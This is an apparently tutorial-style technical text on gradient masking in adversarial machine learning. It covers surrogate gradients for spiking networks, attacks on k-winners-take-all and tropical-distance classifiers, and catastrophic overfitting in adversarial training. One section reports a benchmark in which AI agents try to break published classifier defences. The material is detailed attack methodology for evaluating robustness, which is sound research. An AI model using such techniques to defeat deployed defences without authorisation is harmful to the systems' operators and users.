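### Choosing a surrogate for spiking networks

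Spiking networks are a harder test of this repair, because every spiking layer contains a step function. The identity is a poor match for a step, so researchers use a bump centred on the neuron's firing threshold. One common choice is

g(u) = α / ( 2 · [1 + (παu/2)²] )

where u is the neuron's voltage minus its threshold and α controls the sharpness. With α = 2, the surrogate slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at u = 1. With α = 20, it is 10 at the threshold and 0.01 at u = 1. A sharp bump resembles the true step more closely, but it brings back the vanishing gradient for neurons far from their thresholds.

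Spiking networks need a surrogate gradient for training, and attackers often reuse it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security, and instead attacks each image with several surrogates until one succeeds. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested seven surrogates without changing the forward pass. Attack success differed greatly between them, although earlier work had found that the choice mattered little for training. The worst surrogate also varied between experiments, so an evaluator cannot safely rely on a single default.

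An attacker may not know which surrogate the designers used, because it doesn't affect the finished network's outputs. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, derive one from the step function. They compare the neuron's output at two voltages on either side of the current one, much as SPSA estimates a slope from pairs of points. The difference is zero unless the threshold lies between the two voltages, but averaging over random distances between them produces a smooth bump.

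In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjust the sharpness α during the attack, separately for each image, neuron and time step. They track each neuron's average distance from its threshold and make α inversely proportional to it. In a simplified version with one of their typical settings, α would be about 31 for a neuron with an average distance of 0.1 and about 3 for one with a distance of 1. This gives each neuron the sharpest bump that still leaves it a usable slope. They combine this with a version of PGD that adapts its step size for each pixel.

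The table compares attacks using the surrogate from training with attacks using the adaptive one. Both use the same optimiser, 100 iterations and a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's predictions under attack, and CIFAR10-DVS is a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera.

| Dataset | Neuron type | Training | Attack success, training surrogate | Attack success, adaptive surrogate |
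|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Leaky | Adversarial | 75.1% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Parallel | Adversarial | 78.6% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Leaky | TRADES | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Leaky | Adversarial | 35.4% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Leaky | TRADES | 33.9% | 36.8% |

For the parallel neurons, almost all the apparent robustness came from the choice of surrogate. On the network in the last row, by contrast, four other methods also did no better than 34%, so either little masking remained or all the attacks shared a weakness.

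Choosing a good fixed sharpness gives much of the improvement without the adaptive method. On the network in the first row, the attack succeeded on 75.1% of images with the triangular surrogate from training, 81.1% with a triangle of a single, well-chosen sharpness, and 89.5% with an adaptive triangle. Searching for a good fixed sharpness is therefore a reasonable first repair.

The number of iterations can also change which attack looks best. Bu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* that a gradient based on neurons' average firing rates outperformed the ordinary surrogate. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on most of their networks after 100 iterations. They note that earlier comparisons used only 10 iterations and suggest that the rate-based attack improves faster only at first.

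One hundred iterations of the adaptive attack on 256 images took 15.4 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor, compared with 11.3 seconds for the training surrogate, and used 43% more memory. The number of iterations adds more to the computing time, because the loss began to level off only at about 1,000, whereas adversarial training for spiking networks typically uses 5 to 10.

### When odd results are not masking

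Some odd results on spiking networks have explanations other than masked gradients. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking object detectors, which locate and label objects in a picture. Ten steps of PGD reduced one detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.528 to 0.042, but the detector, EMS-YOLO, still reported 71% as many objects as before. A hundred steps of Auto-PGD, a stronger attack, left a slightly higher score, 0.056, and only 11% as many objects. Because the stronger attack did less damage to accuracy, the result looks like a sign of masked gradients.

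Kang and Baek argue against that reading with three findings. Transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial examples made on another model, had no effect. A probe aimed at the neurons' internal voltages affected only this detector. The number of reported objects fell steadily as PGD took more steps. The third finding is the most persuasive, because the attack minimises the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy, and the stronger version removed more detections. The gradient was therefore useful for the attack's objective. This evidence comes from one detector, and EMS-YOLO is still not robust, since its accuracy collapsed under both attacks.

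*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) makes a weaker case. It studies spiking networks that seem robust without deliberate defence and whose input gradients contain many zeros. The paper uses the length of the gradient to rule out masking, but a long gradient can still point in a useless direction. The paper also suggests that the zeros make gradient-based attacks less effective, which would be a form of masking unless the decision boundary had moved too. A gradient-free attack would be a better test.

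### Attacking a smooth copy

Replacing the flat layer in both passes gives an exact gradient, but for a different model, so the attack searches for that model's mistakes. In the rounding example, the smooth version has a margin of 0.2 − x², which reaches zero at x = 0.447. An attack looking for the smallest change would stop just past that point, for instance at 0.448. The real model rounds 0.448 to 0.4 and still classifies it correctly, because its boundary is at 0.45. In a deep network, the later layers also receive values that the real flat layer would never produce, so their derivatives may be misleading too.

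Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer in both the forward and backward passes did not work at all against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

One exception is EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which store their activations in 2 bits. Its designers had already used a surrogate gradient for the rounding and reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the vote with an average of the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on that. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original budget. The average does not always match the vote, in which two networks can outvote the third however confident it is, but its mistakes were similar enough for the attack to work.

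A transfer attack works best when the copy of the model keeps the original weights and changes only the flat part. According to Huang and colleagues, attacks made on a full-precision network are often more successful against a quantised model than against an unquantised one.

A separately trained copy is less reliable, even if it has the same architecture, because two networks that start from different random weights can represent images quite differently. Tramèr's team note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed transfer attack is poor evidence for a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

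### Averaging across many small plateaus

The repair that needs the most computation is for functions broken into many tiny pieces. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed an activation function that creates these pieces on purpose. It keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, a layer with values (3, 2.9, 1) outputs (3, 0, 0), but raising the second value to 3.1 changes the output to (0, 3.1, 0). Small changes to the image therefore make the network's output jump, and the gradient between jumps does not predict how the output will change at the next one.

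Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When plotted, the margin stayed roughly constant and then jumped, even for changes of less than 0.1%. They then estimated the average slope over a much wider area at each step, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255.

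| Network on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The second row is more striking because adversarial training alone normally provides some real robustness at this perturbation budget. The activation function seems to have removed that robustness, probably by preventing the training attack from finding useful examples. The repaired attack took 100 steps, or about two million perturbed inputs per image. An evaluator who has only enough compute to run it on a few images can still learn whether the reported accuracy is credible.

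### AI agents that build the repair

Reading a defence's code and working out what to replace is often more work than the computation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work, using 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent counts as breaking a defence if its attack reduces accuracy to less than half the original level.

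The researchers divided the work into four stages. The agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on the published code, had fewer successes across them.

| Stage | Defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Twenty of the 40 failures came before gradients were involved. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. Among the defences that the best agent could run, the hardest step was making the gradient useful. In one case, the agent wrote a custom gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which was not zero but gave no useful direction.

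Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Carlini and colleagues reported better results in the conference version of the paper. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents are much better at long software tasks, so agents could probably score higher now. Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models, which may keep more than half their accuracy under the best possible attack.

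## A full example: image classifiers built on tropical distance

In *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, Pasque, Teska and colleagues (2024) changed only the last layer of an ordinary image classifier. The new network had as many parameters as the old one, took about as long to train, and seemed to withstand the Carlini-Wagner attack. In 2025, Grindstaff and colleagues adapted that attack to the new layer, and it then succeeded on most images. The layer is simple enough to work through by hand, and it has exact plateaus, kinks and regions where two classes tie.

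### A last layer that measures distances

By the time an image reaches the last layer, the network has turned it into a list of numbers called features. The networks for handwritten digits had 64 of them. An ordinary last layer, called a linear layer, gives each class a weighted sum of the features. The tropical layer instead learns one point for each class, its centre, and computes the tropical distance from the features x to each centre v:

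d(x, v) = max(xᵢ − vᵢ) − min(xᵢ − vᵢ)

The classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. If the features are (4, 1, 2) and a centre is (1, 1, 1), the differences are (3, 0, 1), and the distance is the largest difference minus the smallest, 3 − 0 = 3. Adding the same number to every feature changes the largest and smallest differences equally, so the distance stays the same.

Earlier researchers had used such layers to analyse evolutionary trees. Pasque and colleagues argue that training moves each centre towards a point with the smallest total tropical distance to the examples of its class. Attack software expects the highest score to win, so they subtracted each distance from 50. With these scores, the margin is the distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the distance to the correct one:

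m(x) = min d(x, vᵢ) − d(x, v_y), with the minimum taken over all i ≠ y

The published code also adds a learned constant to each distance. These constants can move the decision boundary, but they do not change the slope of any distance.

### A gradient with two nonzero entries

Suppose the largest difference is at position a and the smallest is at position b. Near that input, the distance is

d(x, v) = (x_a − v_a) − (x_b − v_b)

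A small increase in x_a raises the distance by the same amount, a small increase in x_b lowers it by the same amount, and a small change to any other feature has no effect. The gradient is therefore +1 at a, −1 at b and 0 everywhere else. With 64 features, 62 entries are zero, whereas in a linear layer every feature normally affects the scores. The two nonzero entries stay the same size however far the input is from the centre. They change position only when a different feature comes to have the largest or smallest difference, and the distance has a kink at that point.

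The previous layer can remove one of the two entries. The 64 features come from ReLUs, so if the smallest difference belongs to an inactive ReLU, the −1 never reaches the pixels.

Even so, the pixel gradient of a single distance may not be sparse, because each active feature can depend on many pixels. The plateaus appear when we subtract one distance from another to get the margin.

### A plateau beside a boundary

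Pasque and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes and three features. Let the centres be A = (0, 0, 0) and B = (1, 0.5, 0), and suppose an image of class A has the features (−1, 3, 0). Its differences from A are (−1, 3, 0), so the distance is 4. Its differences from B are (−2, 2.5, 0), so the distance is 4.5. The network classifies the image correctly with a margin of 0.5. (A ReLU cannot output −1, but the features (0, 4, 1) have the same distances.)

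The next table changes only the first feature.

| First feature | Distance to A | Distance to B | Margin | Slope of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 13 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.75 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Both distances change by the same amount across the first three rows, so the margin between them stays at 0.5. The decision boundary is where the first feature equals 0.5, but the margin doesn't start to shrink until that feature rises above zero.

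The general rule is that the margin is flat wherever both distances use the same largest and smallest coordinates. In that case, the features cancel:

m(x) = [ (x_a − B_a) − (x_b − B_b) ] − [ (x_a − A_a) − (x_b − A_b) ] = (A_a − B_a) − (A_b − B_b)

In the example, the second coordinate is the largest and the first is the smallest, so the margin is (0 − 0.5) − (0 − 1) = 0.5. With the third feature fixed at 0, this holds wherever x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0.5. Class A has two other plateaus, one with margin 1 where x₁ < x₂ < 0, and one with margin 0.5 where x₁ < 0 and x₂ < x₁ − 0.5. Class B has three plateaus.

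All of these plateaus are unbounded. An attacker who changes only the first feature must raise it by 100.5 to reach the boundary from x₁ = −100, but by only 0.51 from x₁ = −0.01. Both inputs have a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of zero. An attacker who can change several features at once needs a smaller change to each. From (−1, 3, 0), raising the first feature by 0.75 and lowering the third by 0.75 reaches the boundary.

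A classifier can work well with only three features. Pasque and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with three features before the tropical layer, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on test images.

### How the attack returns to its start

To study the Carlini-Wagner attack on this example, Pasque and colleagues worked directly with the features and measured the size of the change with tropical distance too. If x is the original and x′ the altered input, the attack minimises

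m(x′) + c · d(x, x′)

Here c multiplies the size of the change, not the penalty for a correct classification. On the plateau, m(x′) is constant, so only the size term has a slope. Suppose the search for an adversarial version of (−1, 3, 0) starts at (−0.8, 3, 0). The margin there is still 0.5, and the size term is 0.2c. The attack can reduce the total only by moving the first feature back towards −1. A smaller c makes the slope less steep but does not reverse it.

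If the search begins at (0.2, 3, 0) instead, the margin falls by 1 for each unit increase in the first feature, while the size term rises by c. If c is below 1, the attack continues to the boundary. The result for the same model therefore depends on which side of x₁ = 0 the search begins.

At x₁ = 0 exactly, the result also depends on the software, because the first and third features tie for the smallest difference from A. If the software assigns the whole −1 to the first feature, the two distances have the same gradient, so the attack stalls. If it splits the −1 equally between the two features, the margin's gradient is (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which leads the attack towards the boundary. To draw the attack's path, Pasque and colleagues used the ordinary gradient inside each region and "one natural flow from the subgradient" on the borders, without giving a formula.

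### When ties fill a region

The constant margin on a plateau can be zero, in which case the two classes tie throughout the region. The formula above gives zero when A_a − B_a equals A_b − B_b, so that two coordinates of the difference between the centres are equal, which is the condition Criado and colleagues proved. In one example from Pasque and colleagues, the centres are (5, 5, 0) and (−7, −7, 0). The classes tie wherever the first feature is below −7 and the second is above 5, or the first is above 5 and the second is below −7.

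If B is instead (1, w, 0), with w between 0 and 3, the margin at (−1, 3, 0) is 1 − w. This is 0.001 when w is 0.999 and −0.001 when w is 1.001, so a very small shift of one centre changes the predicted class of the whole plateau. If training produced near-ties like this, the model would be correct by only a tiny margin across large regions where the margin still has no slope.

Pasque and colleagues also describe this sudden change, but their formula places the boundary at x₁ = 0.5 for every w between 0 and 1, which is right only when w is 0.5. When w is 0.75, the input (0.4, 3, 0) is at distance 3 from A and 2.85 from B, so it is classified as B even though x₁ is below 0.5. The plateau example uses w = 0.5, so the error doesn't affect it.

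### The 2024 results

The team tested the layer on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They used a small convolutional network for the two digit datasets and a much larger one, ResNet50, for CIFAR-10. The comparison network, which they call the ReLU model, was identical except that its last layer was linear.

They ran PGD with an L2 budget and with an L∞ budget, SPSA with the same L∞ budget, and SLIDE, which limits the total size of the pixel changes. The L∞ budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 4/255 for the other datasets, and the L2 budgets were 2.8 and 0.87 respectively. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit on the size of the change. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network misclassified, including those it got wrong without an attack.

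| Dataset and last layer | No attack | SLIDE | PGD, L2 | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, L∞ | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.99 | 20.93 | 36.39 | 99.25 | 16.44 | 30.33 |
| MNIST, tropical | 0.71 | 15.01 | 27.59 | 5.97 | 8.74 | 3.91 |
| SVHN, linear | 9.96 | 43.42 | 66.85 | 94.92 | 61.88 | 85.67 |
| SVHN, tropical | 10.56 | 42.04 | 75.17 | 42.20 | 68.65 | 36.33 |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 29.61 | 54.51 | 88.60 | 85.48 | 86.72 | 83.79 |
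| CIFAR-10, tropical | 29.13 | 51.81 | 73.39 | 60.1 | 71.54 | 59.86 |

The tropical network did better than the linear one under every attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on SVHN both versions of PGD were more effective against the tropical network. The largest difference was under the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, where the tropical network misclassified 5.97% of images and the linear network misclassified 99.25%. Pasque and colleagues concluded that their network was especially robust against this attack.

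Building a layer from maxima is not enough to produce this result. The team also tested a maxout network, which computes each score as the difference between two maxima. It misclassified 92.37% of MNIST images under L2 PGD, more than the linear network did, and 99.41% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, about the same as the linear network.

### What the warning signs indicate

The Carlini-Wagner attack is unlimited, yet it left about 94% of the images correctly classified on the tropical MNIST network. Frequent failure by an unlimited attack is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

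The table's other columns are enough to show that many of those images were vulnerable, so the unlimited attack's failures did not measure robustness. L2 PGD, limited to a distance of 2.8, made the network misclassify 27.59% of the test images. The unlimited attack therefore failed where the limited attack succeeded on at least 21.6% of the test images. The same calculation gives at least 33.0% on SVHN and 13.3% on CIFAR-10.

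The comparison between SPSA and PGD looks more reassuring. SPSA did worse than PGD on the tropical networks for all three datasets, with 3.91% against 8.74% on MNIST.

But SPSA can stall on the same plateaus. It was set to stop once its loss fell below zero. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the loss was probably the margin, which the Carlini-Wagner attack also tried to reduce. SPSA also estimated the slope by comparing images whose pixels differed from the current image by only 0.01 in each direction, so it would measure no slope on a plateau wider than that.

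PGD may have done more damage than an attack with no size limit because it used cross-entropy instead of the margin. The margin compares the correct class with one other class, so it is flat when the distances for those two classes use the same largest and smallest coordinates. Cross-entropy depends on all ten distances, so it usually keeps a small slope if even one less likely class uses different coordinates. L∞ PGD takes a full step however small the slope is. Pasque and colleagues did not test this explanation.

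Passing a comparison with SPSA would be weak evidence in any case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, showed none of the five signs, yet an attack that averaged its gradients over the noise still broke it.

The results for the linear networks are also in doubt, because SPSA did more damage than PGD to the linear network on MNIST and SVHN, which suggests that PGD was weak there. The L2 version of PGD may have taken too few steps. It took 100 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as in the usual version, the attack could move at most 1 from its random start, while the MNIST budget was 2.8.

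The tests used only one budget for each norm and included no single-step attack or random sampling, so they cannot show whether the other three signs are present.

### The adversarially trained versions

Pasque and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained with L∞ PGD.

| Dataset and last layer | No attack | SLIDE | PGD, L2 | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, L∞ | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
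| MNIST, linear | 0.61 | 9.81 | 15.34 | 99.55 | 3.19 | 2.94 |
| MNIST, tropical | 0.66 | 11.15 | 12.37 | 22.38 | 3.21 | 2.77 |
| SVHN, linear | 9.41 | 29.76 | 42.77 | 95.05 | 35.74 | 28.60 |
| SVHN, tropical | 11.09 | 32.84 | 44.02 | 93.75 | 37.20 | 31.04 |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 32.01 | 42.30 | 67.46 | 85.31 | 65.08 | 55.16 |
| CIFAR-10, tropical | 31.69 | 42.57 | 67.08 | 66.35 | 64.67 | 54.84 |

Adversarial training removed most of the difference between the two layers. Under L∞ PGD, their error rates were within 1.5 percentage points of each other on every dataset. The adversarially trained linear network also did better under this attack than the tropical network without adversarial training. On SVHN, for example, it misclassified 35.74% of images, compared with 68.65% for the tropical network.

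On the tropical SVHN network, adversarial training raised the share of images misclassified under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 42.20% to 93.75%, but lowered the share under L2 PGD from 75.17% to 44.02%. Pasque and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the tropical network less robust by straightening the decision boundary and cancelling the effect of the tropical layer. The PGD results don't fit that conclusion, because the tropical network resisted PGD better after adversarial training on all three datasets. A simpler explanation is that the training made the network more robust and also gave the Carlini-Wagner attack a more useful gradient.

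Both can be true because the success rate of an unlimited attack mainly measures whether the search works. The size of the changes the attack needs is a better measure of robustness. On the tropical SVHN network, the average L2 change rose from 0.82 to 0.94 after adversarial training.

### The repaired attack

Grindstaff and colleagues kept the tropical layer and changed the attack. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's threshold to tropical distance, so the attack acts on every coordinate close to the largest or smallest, instead of only one of each. They also ran the attack from ten random starting points.

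The table gives its success rates in their experiments with handwritten digits. LeNet5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s.

| Attack on the tropical layer | First network | LeNet5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Carlini-Wagner attack | 42% | 61% |
| With the threshold | 63% | 72% |
| With the threshold and ten random starts | 87% | 98% |

The share of images that survived fell from 39% to 2% on LeNet5 and from 58% to 13% on the other network. An attack with no size limit should not fail on 13% of images either, so some of its searches were probably still getting stuck.

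The original attack's 42% is also far above the 5.97% that Pasque and colleagues reported on MNIST. The networks or the attack settings must have differed, so the two results do not measure the repair's effect on the 2024 network. The difference also suggests that the layer's apparent protection depends heavily on such details. The 2024 attack tried ten values of its constant, with up to 1,000 iterations for each, and ended a search early when it stopped making progress. Stopping early saves time on an ordinary network, but on a plateau it can end the search before the attack has made any progress.

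### Zero slope or oscillation

The two papers explain the original attack's failure differently. Pasque and colleagues attribute it to regions where the margin has no slope and the size penalty returns the attack to its starting point. Grindstaff and colleagues say the attack oscillates across kinks because the gradient has few nonzero entries.

These explanations are compatible, since an attack can stall in one region and oscillate in another. The 2024 paper contains a version of the second explanation. The gradient of a tropical distance changes only when a different coordinate becomes the largest or smallest, so gradient descent can pass through a thin set of best solutions without stopping. Pasque and colleagues report observing this in their experiments.

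On the first network, the threshold raised the success rate by 21 percentage points, and the random starts raised it by another 24. On LeNet5, the gains were 11 and 26 points. Random starts do little against oscillation, so their larger gains on both networks suggest that flat regions, or other places where a search gets stuck, were part of the problem.

The threshold does not isolate the effect of oscillation, however, because it can also give the attack a slope to follow on a plateau. There, the two distances share their most extreme coordinates but may differ in the next ones, and once the threshold includes those, the features no longer cancel. In the example with three features, the remaining coordinate is far from either extreme, so the threshold would have to move a long way to include it. With 64 features, several coordinates are likely to be close to one.

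A direct test would record the margin's gradient at every step of the original attack to see whether the gradient was exactly zero or kept reversing.

### How large the changes were

The average size of a successful change seems to be another way to compare the two layers. In 2024, the Carlini-Wagner attack produced these average L2 changes on the networks without adversarial training.

| Dataset | Linear: images misclassified | Linear: average change | Tropical: images misclassified | Tropical: average change |
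|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.25% | 2.28 | 5.97% | 1.48 |
| SVHN | 94.92% | 0.63 | 42.20% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.48% | 0.55 | 60.1% | 0.87 |

The averages cover only the images on which the attack succeeded, so they don't reliably show which network is easier to fool. The tropical network's smaller average change on MNIST may not mean it is easier to fool there, nor may its larger average on the other two datasets mean it is harder to fool. On MNIST, the tropical average covers about 6% of the images, perhaps those that were already closest to the boundary, while the linear average covers nearly all of them.

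The larger averages on SVHN and CIFAR-10 may also overstate the distance to the boundary, because an attack that searches badly may find an adversarial example without finding the nearest one. A fair comparison would use the same images for both layers and an attack that succeeds on nearly all of them. The repaired attack comes close to this on LeNet5, where it fails on only 2% of images. On the other network it fails on 13%. An average over its successes would leave those images out, and the attack may have failed on them because they are the most robust or because it searched badly.

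### What robustness may remain

The repair shows that most images have adversarial examples, but not how many of those examples lie within a fixed budget. The tropical layer may still move the decision boundary somewhat further from the images. For the L∞ budgets, the more damaging of PGD and SPSA against each network in the 2024 tests gives the following upper bounds on robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Linear | Tropical | Difference |
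|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 69.7% | 91.3% | 21.6 points |
| SVHN | 14.3% | 31.4% | 17.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 28.5% | 15.2 points |

These differences are the best remaining evidence in favour of the layer, but a better attack could reduce or remove them. The two networks' nearly equal results after adversarial training are a reason for doubt. If the layer itself moved the boundary much further away, some of that advantage should have remained when both networks received the same training. However, adversarial training may produce the same improvement in a different way, leaving the layer little to add.

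The 2024 tests did not include AutoAttack, Square Attack, a decision-based attack or PGD with several losses. A decision-based attack would be especially informative here because a plateau cannot stop it. PGD with several losses would have tested whether cross-entropy avoids the margin's plateaus.

Another test that takes little compute is to attack with a surrogate gradient, computed by replacing the maximum and minimum with smooth versions. In the earlier example, at (−1, 3, 0) with β = 1, the surrogate gradient of the margin is about (−0.16, −0.02, 0.18). An attack that takes sign-based steps of 0.1 would raise the first feature and lower the third, and the exact layer would misclassify the input after eight steps. The true gradient is zero for the first five steps. A real attack would have to change pixels instead of features, so this calculation shows only that the last layer would not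 necessarily stop such an attack.

In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), three of whom were on the 2024 team, used tropical distance in a transformer, a different kind of network that repeatedly compares the items in its input with one another. They tested it on eleven algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest routes through a graph, and reported that it remained stable under adversarial attacks. On one problem, deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target, the tropical version scored 85% on altered inputs, compared with 2% for an ordinary transformer.

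The procedure made these alterations at random, changing each input with probability 0.5 using a random integer from a fixed range. It did not search for the most damaging change. For the problem of adding up to a target, the training numbers lay between −5 and 5 and the integers ranged from 10 to 30, so the changes were also large. The results concern resistance to large random errors and do not show that image classifiers can withstand the 2025 attack.

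Hashemi and colleagues also cite a theorem that gives tropical linear layers a slope bound of 1, so these layers never move two inputs further apart in tropical distance. The guarantee holds for those layers, but the full network also contains ordinary linear layers, a logarithm and an exponential, all of which can magnify a small change. Nor does the guarantee cover the image classifiers as a whole, because many ordinary layers lie between the pixels and the tropical distance.

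## Training a robust model when gradients vanish

Adversarial training made the image classifiers in the last section more robust to PGD than the tropical layer did. But it attacks the model throughout training, usually by following the gradient, so a flat region can interfere with training as well as testing. Training can also produce misleading gradients in a model that began with useful ones.

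### The training objective on a plateau

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation over the weights θ of a maximum over the change δ:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum taken over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f_θ gives the model's scores. Each training step attacks a batch of images with the weights held fixed, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack only approximates the inner maximum.

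Model A from the first section has a margin of 1 up to x = 0.01 and −1 beyond it. Its two-class cross-entropy loss is 0.31 before the boundary and 1.31 after it. For an input at x = 0 and a budget of 0.1, the maximum loss is 1.31, but PGD stays at x = 0, where the loss is 0.31. The weight update then lowers the loss on the clean input, as ordinary training would, and nothing pushes the boundary away from 0.01. If PGD starts from a random point on a wide plateau, it returns that point, so the model trains on inputs with random noise added.

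Some methods also penalise differences between the model's outputs on the clean and altered images. On a plateau the attack leaves the image unchanged, so the penalty is zero. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* adds two terms to the ordinary loss to bound the loss under attack, but both depend on how far the scores have moved, so they are also zero on a plateau.

A saturated loss is worse for training than a rounding step near the input. The gradient for the weights is computed from the gradient for the scores, so if the gradient for the scores has rounded to zero, the image has no effect on the weights. When the flat part is a rounding step near the input, the later layers can still learn from the clean image.

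### How training can mask the gradient

A model trained against a one-step attack can reach a low training loss by moving the decision boundary away from the images, or by bending the loss surface so that the attack's single step does little harm. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that both solutions minimise the training objective if the model is flexible enough.

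They found the second solution in an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin's team had trained against a one-step attack, which moves each image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table compares the classifier's error rates with those of an ordinary network of the same design, at a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
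| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained network worked better when the first step was random than when it followed the gradient at the original image. Gradients were larger on average than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so this was not a plateau. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the gradient masking to sharp curvature close to the images.

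To fix this, they generated some of the adversarial training examples on other networks with fixed weights, so that the model could not weaken those attacks by changing its own gradient. The highest error under attacks transferred from other networks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. Attacks computed directly on the model, with two steps or with a random first step, remained about as effective as before. The method therefore helps mainly against attackers who cannot see the model.

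The masking develops during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that one-step and iterative attacks raise the loss by similar amounts early on, but a large difference appears later. When training uses PGD, the difference stays small. Comparing the two losses during training is therefore a simple way to detect masking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

During training, accuracy under PGD sometimes drops abruptly to zero while the model still resists the one-step attack it is trained on. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the name "catastrophic overfitting" for this failure. Gomes's network that resisted the fast gradient sign method but not PGD fits this description.

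In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, or pass through the training data. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. These are the results from before and after the collapse.

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
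|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Accuracy under the one-step attack also rose. It reached 86% even under a three-step PGD attack, which made the model look more robust. That attack was a weak test in any case, because its three steps of 2/255 add up to only 6/255, less than the perturbation limit of 8/255. By this stage the training attack had almost no effect, so the model was essentially training on clean images.

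Pan also examined why training does not reverse the collapse, moving the weights in a straight line from their recent average to their values after the collapse and repeating the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Because the training loss was nearly flat along this path, it did little to push the weights back.

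Pan suggests that saturated scores create flat regions in which short attacks stall. That explanation seems doubtful for these runs because they used label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions. A cosine near zero also shows only that the one-step attack pointed in an unhelpful direction, not that the loss was flat.

Starting the one-step attack from a random point delays the collapse but may not prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that random starts still fail at larger perturbation budgets. It argues that they help by shrinking the average perturbation, which keeps the attack closer to the region where the gradient is accurate, rather than by making the examples more varied.

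A trainer can also stop before the collapse or return to earlier weights. Pan's method keeps a running average of the weights and restores it when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. In one run, an eight-point threshold led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, while a ten-point threshold triggered the restoration one epoch later and led to 7.9%.

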